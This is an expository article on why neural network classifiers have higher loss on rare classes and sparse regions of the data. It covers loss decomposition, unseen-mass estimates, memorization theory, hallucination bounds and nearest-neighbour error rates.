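# Why rare classes and sparse regions of the data have higher loss in neural network classifiers

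## Rare classes, sparse regions and how their loss is measured

A neural network classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a card payment, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels in a collection of correctly labelled examples. How well the classifier does on a new input depends a good deal on how many similar examples the collection held, and most collections hold far more examples of some classes than of others. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* that very few card transactions are fraudulent and most cancer screenings come back negative. Classifiers tend to do worse on the fraudulent transactions and the cancers than on the more common cases.

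The difficulty of learning rare classes was known before today's networks. Weiss (2004), in *Mining with Rarity*, surveyed it for data mining, with examples such as a set of 937 satellite images, only 41 of which contain oil slicks. Weiss listed several causes: too little data, noise that outweighs the few rare examples, learning methods that default to the common class under uncertainty, and performance metrics that are barely affected by errors on the rare class.

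### From scores to a loss

For each input the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p̂_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

Here o_j is the logit of class j and p̂_j is its predicted probability. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

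The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the network gave a picture a probability of 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the picture shows a chicken, and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, if it shows a dog. The loss approaches zero as the correct class's probability approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake has a much higher loss than a hesitant one.

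Training lowers the average of this loss over the training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that would reduce the average fastest. For each example, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the true ones (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). For the chicken picture that is 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so a step raises the chicken's logit and lowers the other two in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them. Every training example has the same weight in the average, so a class with one example in a hundred supplies one term in a hundred.

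People usually judge classifiers by accuracy, which differs from the loss used to train them. The 0-1 error of an example is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so it depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest rival logit. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips that sign, so the 0-1 error gives gradient descent no direction to move in. Cross-entropy does give it a direction, because it changes smoothly with the margin. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and it keeps falling as m grows, even after the prediction is right.

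Cross-entropy loss and accuracy do not always change together. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, trained a network on small colour photographs in ten equally large classes. Between passes 4 and 9 through the data (counting from 0), the loss on the training images fell from 0.66 to 0.16. On 5,000 images held back from training, the loss rose from 0.77 to 1.13 while accuracy barely changed, from 73.7% to 73.6%. The network made about as many mistakes as before but assigned higher probability to its wrong answers. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) had similarly reported that test cross-entropy rises as networks grow larger while classification error stays flat. Accuracy can also change while the loss stays nearly constant. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that networks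 with very small starting weights can reach high accuracy before the loss has changed much, then lose that accuracy and regain it only much later. The accuracy gap between two classes therefore does not determine the size of the gap in their cross-entropy.

The CIFAR-10 log also shows why training loss and test loss need to be distinguished. Training loss is the average over the examples the network learned from. Test loss is the average over new examples, and it estimates the expected loss on future inputs. The distinction matters a great deal for rare classes. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked each class separately in 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. By the end of training, the networks classified nearly all the training examples of both classes correctly, but they generally did worse on the minority class in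 the test data. Some of these datasets are tiny (one has seven minority examples in total, so a 20% test split would hold one or two), so the pattern across all 30 is stronger evidence than any single figure.

### The loss within a class and the loss on average

Write π_c for the prior of class c, meaning its share of all examples, and L_c for its per-class loss, the expected loss on examples of that class alone. The average loss L is then

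L = Σ_c π_c L_c

The formula holds for any loss, because drawing a random example is equivalent to drawing a class and then an example from it. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (Weiss, 2012) makes the same point about accuracy, and *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) writes the risk of a two-class problem this way. On a finite training set, counts replace the priors, and the average loss over the class's examples replaces L_c.

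If 99% of examples belong to one class and 1% to the other, a classifier that always predicts the majority class is 99% accurate, even though it misclassifies every minority example. Its error is 0 on the majority class and 1 on the minority class, so its average error is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Average cross-entropy can also hide poor performance on a rare class, though less obviously. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the class shares, 0.99 and 0.01, has a loss of −log 0.99, about 0.01, on the majority class and −log 0.01, about 4.61, on the minority class. Its average loss is 0.056. A classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on both. By learning only the class shares, a network can therefore cut its average loss by 92% while its loss on the minority class rises nearly sevenfold.

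The claim that rare classes have higher loss concerns the per-class loss L_c, which is also easy to confuse with the class's contribution to the average loss, π_c L_c. When the network gives each class a probability of one half, the minority contributes 1% of the average loss. Once the network has learned the class shares, the minority contributes more than four fifths of it, because the majority's loss has almost vanished. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues write that without some correction minority samples would "play little role in the loss function", which is true at fifty-fifty but not after the network has learned the class shares.

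One way to correct the measurement is to use a balanced loss. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) defines it by dividing each error by the prior probability of the true class, so that every class counts equally. A classifier that always predicts the majority class then scores no better than random guessing. Many benchmarks get the same effect by pairing a skewed training set with a test set that has equal numbers from each class. Average accuracy on such a benchmark gives rare classes much more weight than average accuracy on a hospital's actual stream of patients.

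### Three kinds of rarity

A class is rare when its prior is small. A subgroup can also be rare within a common class. Weiss gives the example of botulism patients in a dataset that labels people only "sick" or "healthy", where most of the sick have colds. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019) reports that handwritten fours with a closed, triangular top make up 6% of the fours in a standard training set. Often nobody has labelled the subgroup, so the per-class loss can hide it just as the overall average hides a rare class. The decomposition above also applies within a class, with subgroup shares in place of priors.

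Finally, a region of the input space can be sparse, meaning that the local density p(x), the probability per unit volume of drawing a training input near x, is low there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate this density with a common method in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. They find the distance r from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among n examples, then divide k by n times the volume of a ball of radius r. The farther away that neighbour is, the lower the estimated density. The estimate also depends on the space used to measure distance. Li and colleagues use the activations of the network's last hidden layer, where two photographs can be close neighbours even if their pixels differ greatly. They also estimate the density of each class separately and scale k to the size of the class, so that the estimate reflects how the examples of a class are spread out rather than how common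 the class is.

That last step is necessary because the three kinds of rarity don't always occur together. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs are single numbers. The common class has 970 examples spread evenly over 97 units, or ten per unit, plus a subgroup of 20 spread over another 20 units, or one per unit. The rare class has ten examples packed into a tenth of a unit, a density of 100 per unit. The rare class therefore occupies the densest region, while the sparsest region belongs to the class that supplies 99% of the data. If the subgroup were packed into half a unit, it would be just as rare but no longer sparse. An explanation based on distance to the nearest training example predicts higher loss for the spread-out subgroup than for the rare class, while one based on class priors predicts the opposite.

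Datasets with the same class proportions can also have very different numbers of rare examples. Weiss compares a dataset of 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples with one of 10 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is 100 in both. But 10,000 examples may represent the positive class quite well, while 10 probably will not.

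### Where a gap can come from

A network trained to minimize average loss usually has higher expected loss on new examples from a class, subgroup or region with few training examples than on new examples from well-represented parts of the data. No theorem guarantees this for every rare class. Mustapha and colleagues found one dataset, with an imbalance ratio of 110 and well-separated classes, on which classification was as good for the minority class as for the majority. Where a gap does appear, at least five things could have caused it.

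Classes may overlap, so that an input does not determine its label. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photograph that shows a shirt with probability 0.6 and a T-shirt with probability 0.4. The best possible classifier reports those probabilities, and its expected loss on such photographs is 0.67. More data cannot reduce this minimum, so it helps to distinguish excess loss, the part above it. The classifier's loss is 0.51 when the garment is a shirt and 0.92 when it is a T-shirt, and if it has to name one label, it will name "shirt" and get every such T-shirt wrong. Lowering a class's prior makes it the less probable label in more of these ambiguous cases, so even a perfect classifier can have a gap in loss between classes.

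A classifier may have high loss on an input because few or no training examples lie near it. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes this problem for an estimator that uses nearby data points. Where the density is low, the estimator has few points to use, so its estimate of the class probability is inaccurate. More data from that region would help, whereas it would not help where classes overlap. Li and colleagues drew a similar distinction using a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped classes. A score for ambiguity between classes detected the errors near the boundary but missed those far from any training data, and a score for atypicality did the reverse.

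A rare class may have higher loss because training stopped before the network had fitted its examples. The gap is then visible in the training loss, and further steps should shrink it. If the network has overfitted instead, the training loss is low for every class but the test loss is high for the rare one. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues find that ordinary training routines overfit minority samples in this way. Overfitting goes together with having few examples but is a separate problem, since the same examples might have supported a better classifier.

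A rare class may also have high loss because it is hard to classify. In *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?*, Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag (2026) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing with ten classes of about equal size. Their selected network correctly classified 97% of trousers but only 71% of shirts, and it misclassified most of the remaining shirts as T-shirts, pullovers or coats. Rarity cannot explain this 26-point gap, so a high loss on a rare class is not enough to show that rarity caused it.

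Several of these causes can act on the same class at once. The following sections cover them one at a time, starting with examples that never appear in the training set.

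## Waiting for the first example: hitting times, unseen cases and singletons

A network cannot fit examples that it never receives. Suppose that each training example independently has probability p of falling in a given region of the input space, or equally in a given class or subgroup. A hitting time is the number of steps a random process takes to first reach a given set. The sampling hitting time T is the number of draws until a training example first falls in the region. It depends only on the data, whereas the training hitting time is the number of gradient descent steps until the loss on a region first falls below a set level.

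### How long a rare region takes to appear

T equals t when the first t − 1 draws miss the region and the next one hits it, so

P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) p

The number of draws until the first example from a region with probability p follows a geometric distribution. Its mean m satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, because there is always one draw, and with probability 1 − p it misses the region and the wait starts again. Solving gives m = 1/p, so a region that holds one input in a thousand takes 1,000 draws to appear on average. But the wait varies a lot. Half the time the first example arrives within about 0.69/p draws, and about 5% of the time it has still not arrived after 3/p draws.

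The chance that n draws contain no example from the region is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The table below gives this chance for a training set of 10,000 examples. The last column is based on the simplifying assumption that the classifier gets every input in the region wrong until it has seen one example from it, and gets them all right after that.

| Probability of the region | Mean draws to the first example | Chance of no example in 10,000 draws | Expected errors from the region per million test inputs |
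|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 90% | 9 |

Under that assumption, the third column is also the expected error within the region, which rises from almost nothing to 90% as the region becomes rarer. The region's contribution to the average error, p(1 − p)^n, rises and then falls. It peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), where the training set holds about one example from the region on average. Much more common regions contribute less because they almost always appear in training, and much rarer ones contribute less because they seldom come up in testing either.

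A classifier isn't always wrong before the first example arrives. A photograph of an unfamiliar species of bird may look enough like other birds for a network to label it "bird" correctly. Write e₀ for the error within the region when the training set has no example from it, and e₁ for the error when it has at least one. The expected error within the region is then

e₁ + (e₀ − e₁)(1 − p)^n

As p falls, this rises and levels off at e₀. If the common cases already give the right answer, e₀ is close to e₁ and the wait for an example hardly matters. The formula also holds for cross-entropy, with losses in place of error rates.

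One example may also be too few. Each further example takes another 1/p draws on average, so k examples take k/p. The most common region in the table has ten examples on average in a training set of 10,000. The chance that it has none is 0.005%, but the chance that it has fewer than five is 2.9%. If learning the region takes twenty examples, a training set of this size will almost never contain enough.

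The other assumption to check is that examples are independent. Photographs often come from the same video, and fraudulent payments from the same fraudster. If a set of 10,000 images consists of 1,000 independent scenes with ten near-copies of each, the chance of missing a region with probability 0.0001 is 90%, compared with 37% for 10,000 independent images. People who build a dataset can shorten the wait by seeking out examples of a rare class, but only for classes and subgroups that they know to look for.

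### Adding up many rare cases

Most data contain many rare cases, and their contributions to the average error add up. Let case i have probability p_i. The expected total probability of the cases that do not occur in n draws is

E[U_n] = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^n

U_n is the unseen mass, also called the missing mass. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) studies how fast its expected value shrinks. The expected value always tends to zero as n grows, but the rate depends on the distribution. If there are only N cases, the peak calculated above gives a bound that holds for every distribution. Each term in the sum is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the expected unseen mass is at most N/(en). For a thousand cases and 10,000 draws, the bound is 3.7%. For a million cases and the same number of draws, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, and nearly all the probability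 can lie in cases missing from the sample.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses the same sum to explain why the test loss of large neural networks tends to fall as a power of the amount of data. The loss often falls more slowly than 1/√n, which no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters would predict. Hutter looked for the simplest setting that could produce such a curve. In it, each input is a whole number with a fixed label, and the learning algorithm stores every pair it has seen. The algorithm recalls the label if the number comes up again and makes an error if the number is new, so its expected error equals the expected unseen mass.

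If there are m equally likely inputs, the error is (1 − 1/m)^n, or about e^(−n/m), which falls quickly once n exceeds m. The curve is very different when the inputs follow a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the i-th most common input is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some positive α. Inputs become likely to appear once their probability exceeds about 1/n. This happens for ranks up to roughly n^(1/(1+α)). The total probability beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−α), so the error falls as

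E[U_n] ∝ n^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 1 the error is about 0.886/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With α = 0.1 the error falls as n^(-1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much. The decline is slow because there are always rarer cases that haven't appeared yet. With n examples, the errors come mainly from inputs with a probability near 1/n, which is one in a million when n is a million.

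The model may also explain why a rare class has a higher loss than an equally varied common one. Suppose that two classes have the same internal mix of cases, with α = 1, and that learning one doesn't help with the other. If one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, Hutter's formula gives an unseen mass of about 0.9% within the larger class and 8.9% within the smaller one. The 100-fold imbalance thus produces a tenfold gap in error, even though the classes are otherwise equally hard.

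Hutter tried the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occur only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well for moderate n, but the error later fell faster because the text has a finite number of distinct words. Label noise adds two terms to the loss, one that no classifier can remove and one from estimating noisy labels, which falls as 1/√n or 1/n depending on the loss function. The power law from unseen cases remains. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, and does not know whether its exponent holds more widely. Its biggest omission is generalization from one input to similar ones. The analysis would nearly apply if one could divide the inputs in advance into cells of similar items, but Hutter thinks it more plausible that the right division changes as data accumulate.

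In Hutter's average, each case counts in proportion to its frequency. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe a version in which the two come apart. The r-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to r^(−ζ), and it adds an amount proportional to r^(−β) to the loss for as long as it remains unobserved. After n draws, the features observed are roughly those up to rank n^(1/ζ). Adding up the losses beyond that rank gives an excess loss that falls as

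n^(−(β−1)/ζ)

Setting both β and ζ to 1 + α recovers Hutter's exponent. If ζ is 2 and β is 3, the excess loss falls as 1/n, so ten times as much data cuts it tenfold. If β is instead 1.5, it falls as n^(-1/4), and a tenfold cut takes 10,000 times as much data. A balanced loss gives extra weight to errors on rare classes, so if rare features occur mostly in rare classes, it should lower β and make the measured loss fall more slowly.

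Zhao and Ren assume independent draws and learning from a single observation, and note that noisy or correlated data require a richer model. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied the case where one observation is not enough. They generated artificial inputs from class labels by repeatedly replacing each symbol with a short string of simpler symbols, through L levels. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m possible replacement rules. At one level the rules' probabilities follow a Zipf distribution, so some rules are rare.

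A network can learn what a string stands for only from the string's correlation with the class label, and it takes many examples to distinguish that correlation from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that a rule with probability f takes about v·m^(L−1)/f examples to learn, whereas an algorithm that learned the rule at first sight would need about 1/f. With two levels and 25 symbols and rules, one of the settings in which they trained networks, a rule with probability 0.01 takes about 62,500 examples instead of 100. They also assume that the network gets the label right only if it can interpret every part of the input, so one rare part can cause an error. These requirements greatly delay the learning of rare rules but don't change the eventual rate. After a long initial phase, the error falls with Hutter's exponent, and their experiments with convolutional networks agree. When the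 task was to predict the next symbol, however, the hierarchy determined the overall rate, and the rarity of the rules affected only the details of the curve.

### Estimating the unseen mass from singletons

The formulas so far require the probabilities of all the cases, which nobody knows in practice. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way around this, which grew out of Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Their estimate of the unseen mass is the fraction of the sample that consists of singletons, the cases represented by exactly one example:

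unseen mass ≈ (number of singletons) / n

If 1,700 of 10,000 examples are singletons, the chance that the next example is a new case is about 17%. Singletons are the examples whose case doesn't occur among the other n − 1, so they are the ones that would have been new had they arrived last. The expected fraction of singletons is Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is exactly the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws.

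The one missing draw biases the estimate upwards by at most 1/n, but random variation matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which for 10,000 draws means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. The estimate is therefore accurate enough if the unseen mass is 17%, but not if it is 0.01%, when a sample may well contain no singletons. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution.

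The estimate also depends on independent draws. In the collection of 1,000 scenes with ten near-copies of each, counting near-copies as the same case would leave no singletons and put the estimated unseen mass at zero. The estimate also requires a rule for what counts as the same case, which is easy to set for words but harder for photographs, since no two are identical. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distance instead of repetition. The fraction of examples with no other example within a distance r estimates the chance that a new input will lie farther than r from all of them.

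### Singletons and the errors of language models

The estimate applies unusually directly to language models. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected it to plausible false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while an obscure person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never.

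Let sr be the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, the model's error rate err satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the probabilities that the model and the true distribution assign to the set of answers the model rates above a certain threshold. The bound is positive only when the singleton rate is greater than the three corrections combined.

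The number of singletons indicates how many facts the training text lacks. A model could memorize every singleton and still make errors on the missing facts. A calibrated model gives dates about as often as the text does, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and it can only guess those dates. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training. However, the corrections to this figure can be large. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed error is about 19% with a billion training examples but less than 8% with a million, and with 10,000 the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient, calibrated algorithm with an error rate close to sr, so the bound cannot be improved much for large N.

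In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on simple models that generate each item in a sequence from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so a slope of less than one is compatible with the theory. In further experiments, which included larger language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about facts in their training data, and this cut false statements by up to 40%.

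A model can therefore avoid these errors by giving up calibration, and one that always answers "I don't know" avoids them completely. An ordinary classifier can't abstain, because it must name a class for every input. The bound also depends on false answers greatly outnumbering true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version by Kalai and Vempala becomes vacuous once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

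### What a single example is worth

After the first example of a case arrives, the classifier may or may not use it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied this question to explain why neural networks fit nearly all their training labels, including those of bizarre or mislabelled examples. Older theory treated such fitting as a fault because it makes a model more complex without capturing any general pattern.

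Feldman models the data as a mixture of N subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. All members of a subpopulation share a label. The algorithm isn't given the subpopulations' frequencies, which are drawn at random from a list of possible values and then rescaled to sum to one. In the basic version, each subpopulation is a single point, and there is no notion of distance between points. The most interesting case is when a point's label is hard to predict from the labels of other points, so common subpopulations reveal little about rare ones.

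The definition of memorization compares training with and without an example. For an algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input x_i and label y_i,

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i when A trains on S] − P[h(x_i) = y_i when A trains on S without example i]

Here h is the trained classifier, and the probability covers randomness in training. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and in 20% of runs that leave it out. The photograph's memorization value is 0.75, and Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the value exceeds a fixed level such as 0.5. An example that the network would have labeled correctly without training on it has a value near zero, however well the network fits it. In expectation, the average memorization value over the dataset equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data,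 apart from a negligible difference of one example in the sample size.

To put a price on failing to fit a singleton, one has to know how common its subpopulation is likely to be. A subpopulation with frequency f appears exactly once in n draws with probability n·f(1 − f)^(n−1). Averaging f with these probabilities as weights gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once:

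τ₁ = E[f²(1 − f)^(n−1)] / E[f(1 − f)^(n−1)]

If the classifier gets the singleton wrong, it gets that share of future inputs wrong. Feldman's theorem adds up these costs:

error of A ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong)

The term opt is the lowest expected error any algorithm could achieve from the same data. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.

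Feldman works through an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so by the Good–Turing argument the unseen mass is also about 17%. With ten equally likely labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so even the best algorithm has an error of about 15%. Each singleton the algorithm gets wrong adds τ₁, or about 0.47/n, to the error. Getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, and guessing at them adds 90% of that, or about 7 points. With two labels, the best possible error is 8.5% and guessing at the singletons adds 4 points.

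A direct calculation from the same frequencies shows that about three quarters of the 50,000 subpopulations have no training example, though together they make up only 17% of the data. A classifier that memorizes all its training examples is right on every example from the subpopulations represented in training and guesses on the rest.

### Why useful singletons and outliers look alike

Some singletons are not worth fitting because they come from subpopulations so rare that nothing like them will turn up again. Feldman argues that an algorithm cannot pick these examples out. For example, suppose that half of all inputs come from 5,000 subpopulations, each with frequency 1 in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million subpopulations, each with frequency 1 in 100 million. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 1,840 singletons from the more common kind and about 5,000 from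 the rarer kind.

Each of these examples has occurred once, and an algorithm cannot tell from the data which kind it is. The 1,840 useful ones represent 18.4% of future inputs. An algorithm that ignored all singletons and guessed between two labels would get half of those inputs wrong and lose about 9 points of accuracy. The 5,000 outliers represent only 0.005% of future inputs, so fitting them gains almost nothing, but it also does no harm in this model. Memorizing everything is therefore the best policy, even though nearly three quarters of the singletons are outliers. An algorithm given the true frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy.

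This conclusion depends on the shape of the tail. If no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, nearly all singletons are outliers, τ₁ is tiny, and ignoring the singletons does little harm. Real photographs might also show signs of being outliers, such as image corruption. The basic model rules this out because its points have no features.

Label noise weakens the case for memorizing but does not remove it. Feldman shows that fitting a singleton remains the best choice as long as its recorded label is more likely to be correct than any other. The added error from not fitting it shrinks in proportion to the margin between the probability of that label and that of the next most likely one. But when a mislabelled example sits among hundreds of similar, correctly labelled ones, the others reveal the mistake, and fitting the wrong label can do harm. The theory therefore supports memorizing unusual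 examples in sparse parts of the data, but not everywhere.

Limiting memorization should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare subpopulations. Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered the same models' accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In a separate study that Feldman describes, the examples that private models got wrong were outliers or atypical. Private training also adds noise, so the drop in accuracy alone does not prove that reduced memorization is responsible. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory more directly by removing memorized examples from image datasets.

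A model may also lack the capacity to fit a rare subpopulation, however many examples it has. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) placed three clusters in a row, with most of the negative class on the left, the positive class in the middle and a small part of the negative class on the right. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it cannot separate both negative clusters from the positive one between them. If the right-hand cluster makes up 10% of the negative class and the classes are of equal size, the error stays near 5%, because the classifier gets almost the whole cluster wrong. Moving the clusters farther apart doesn't help. A model that could fit a separate cluster brought the error close to zero, so the remaining loss came from the linear classifier's limited capacity, and more data would not have removed it.

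*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) extends Feldman's argument from labels to inputs. One example of a subpopulation is not enough to determine which of its features are typical and which are accidental. Brown and colleagues construct tasks in which every nearly optimal algorithm must store almost all the information in many of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the label. Their proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. If subpopulations share features, examples of a common one can show which details of a rare one to ignore, so an algorithm can learn more from a single example of the rare one.

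For continuous inputs such as photographs, fitting a training example is useful only if it also changes the prediction for similar inputs. Feldman calls this coupling and measures it with a number λ₁ between 0 and 1, which multiplies τ₁ in the bound. If λ₁ is 1, the prediction on a subpopulation's only training example has the same distribution as the prediction on a random member of that subpopulation. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, reaches this value when every member of a subpopulation is closer to all the other members than to any point outside the subpopulation. If the subpopulation is more spread out, one example may affect predictions for only part of it. Feldman expects neural networks to show some coupling because they behave partly like nearest-neighbour classifiers in their last hidden layer, but the theorem takes λ₁ as given.

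## Local density: error grows with distance from the training examples

A training example helps most with test inputs close to it, so the error at a test point depends partly on its distance from the nearest examples. The simplest classifier for studying this is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. We can work out its error almost entirely by hand.

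### How far away the nearest example is

Suppose that inputs have d coordinates and that the density is roughly constant near a test point x. A ball of radius r around x has volume V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius one (about 3.14 when d = 2). Each training input therefore falls in the ball with a probability of about p(x) V r^d, and the chance that all n of them miss it is

P(no example within r) ≈ e^(−n p(x) V r^d)

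This is the chance of missing a rare region in n draws, with the ball as the region. It equals 37% at the radius where the ball holds one training example on average, so a typical distance to the nearest example is

r ≈ (n p(x) V)^(−1/d)

The average distance from a point to its nearest training example depends on the sample size and the density only through their product n p(x), the expected number of training examples per unit volume. At a given point, a density 100 times lower increases this distance as much as a training set 100 times smaller. In two dimensions the average distance is 1/(2√(n p(x))), which is 0.05 where there are 100 examples per unit area and 0.5 where there is one.

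Suppose first that the target is a number f(x) recorded without noise, and that its values at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most L r^b. The exponent b, between 0 and 1, measures smoothness, and b = 1 means the slope never exceeds L. Copying the value of an example at distance r then gives a squared error of at most L² r^(2b), a bound that scales as (n p(x))^(−2b/d).

For noiseless class labels, the rule makes a mistake only if the nearest example lies across a boundary between classes. If the closest boundary is at distance s from x, then

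P(error at x) ≤ e^(−n p(x) V s^d)

In two dimensions, at a point 0.1 from the boundary, this bound is 4% with 100 examples per unit area and 97% with one.

### Label noise and the number of neighbours

Real labels are often noisy. In a two-class problem, an input at x belongs to class 1 with some probability η(x). If η(x) is 0.7, copying one neighbour's label gives the less likely class about 30% of the time, even if the neighbour is very close. The k-nearest-neighbour rule instead estimates η(x) as the fraction of the k closest examples that belong to class 1, and predicts class 1 if that fraction is at least one half.

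The variance of this average is at most 1/(4k). But the k-th neighbour is at a distance of about (k/(n p(x)))^(1/d), leaving out the constant V, and η may be different there. The squared error of the estimate is therefore at most about

1/(4k) + L² (k/(n p(x)))^(2b/d)

The noise term falls as k grows, while the distance term rises. They balance when k is proportional to (n p(x))^(2b/(2b+d)), and both are then proportional to

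(n p(x))^(−2b/(2b+d))

This rate applies to the error in the estimated probability. The excess cross-entropy at x is at least twice the square of that error. The excess 0-1 error is at most twice its absolute value, and it is zero whenever the estimate falls on the correct side of one half.

For b = 1, the table compares a point with another in a region 100 times sparser. The last column gives the increase in training data that would halve the distance to the nearest example.

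| Dimension | Distance to nearest example | Squared error without noise | Squared error with noise and the best k | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times greater | 100 times greater | 10 times greater | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 1.6 times greater | 2.5 times greater | 2.2 times greater | 1,024 times as much |
| 20 | 1.26 times greater | 1.6 times greater | 1.5 times greater | about a million times as much |

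In high dimensions, the gap between dense and sparse regions is small because even the dense regions lack close neighbours.

### The dimension that counts is local

*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) showed that the error of the nearest-neighbour estimate at a point x depends on the dimension of the data near x, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. Photographs of real objects, for example, fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If the data filled all 3,072 dimensions, a 100-fold drop in density would increase the distance to the nearest example by only 0.15%, so local density would hardly matter.

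Kpotufe defines this dimension by how probability changes with radius. The data have local dimension d near x if multiplying the radius of a ball around x by a factor ε < 1 always leaves at least about ε^d of the ball's probability. On a curved sheet, halving the radius leaves about a quarter of the probability, even if the sheet lies in a space with thousands of coordinates. The definition also covers vectors with at most d non-zero entries, and mixtures of several such sets.

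For a target with b = 1, Kpotufe's bound on the squared error has the same two parts as the bound above, but uses the local dimension as d and the probability of a ball around x instead of the density. Kpotufe also shows how to choose k without knowing d, by increasing k until the noise term, about 1/k times a logarithmic factor, is no larger than the squared distance to the k-th neighbour. The resulting rate is close to n^(−2/(2+d)), which no method can beat in the worst case.

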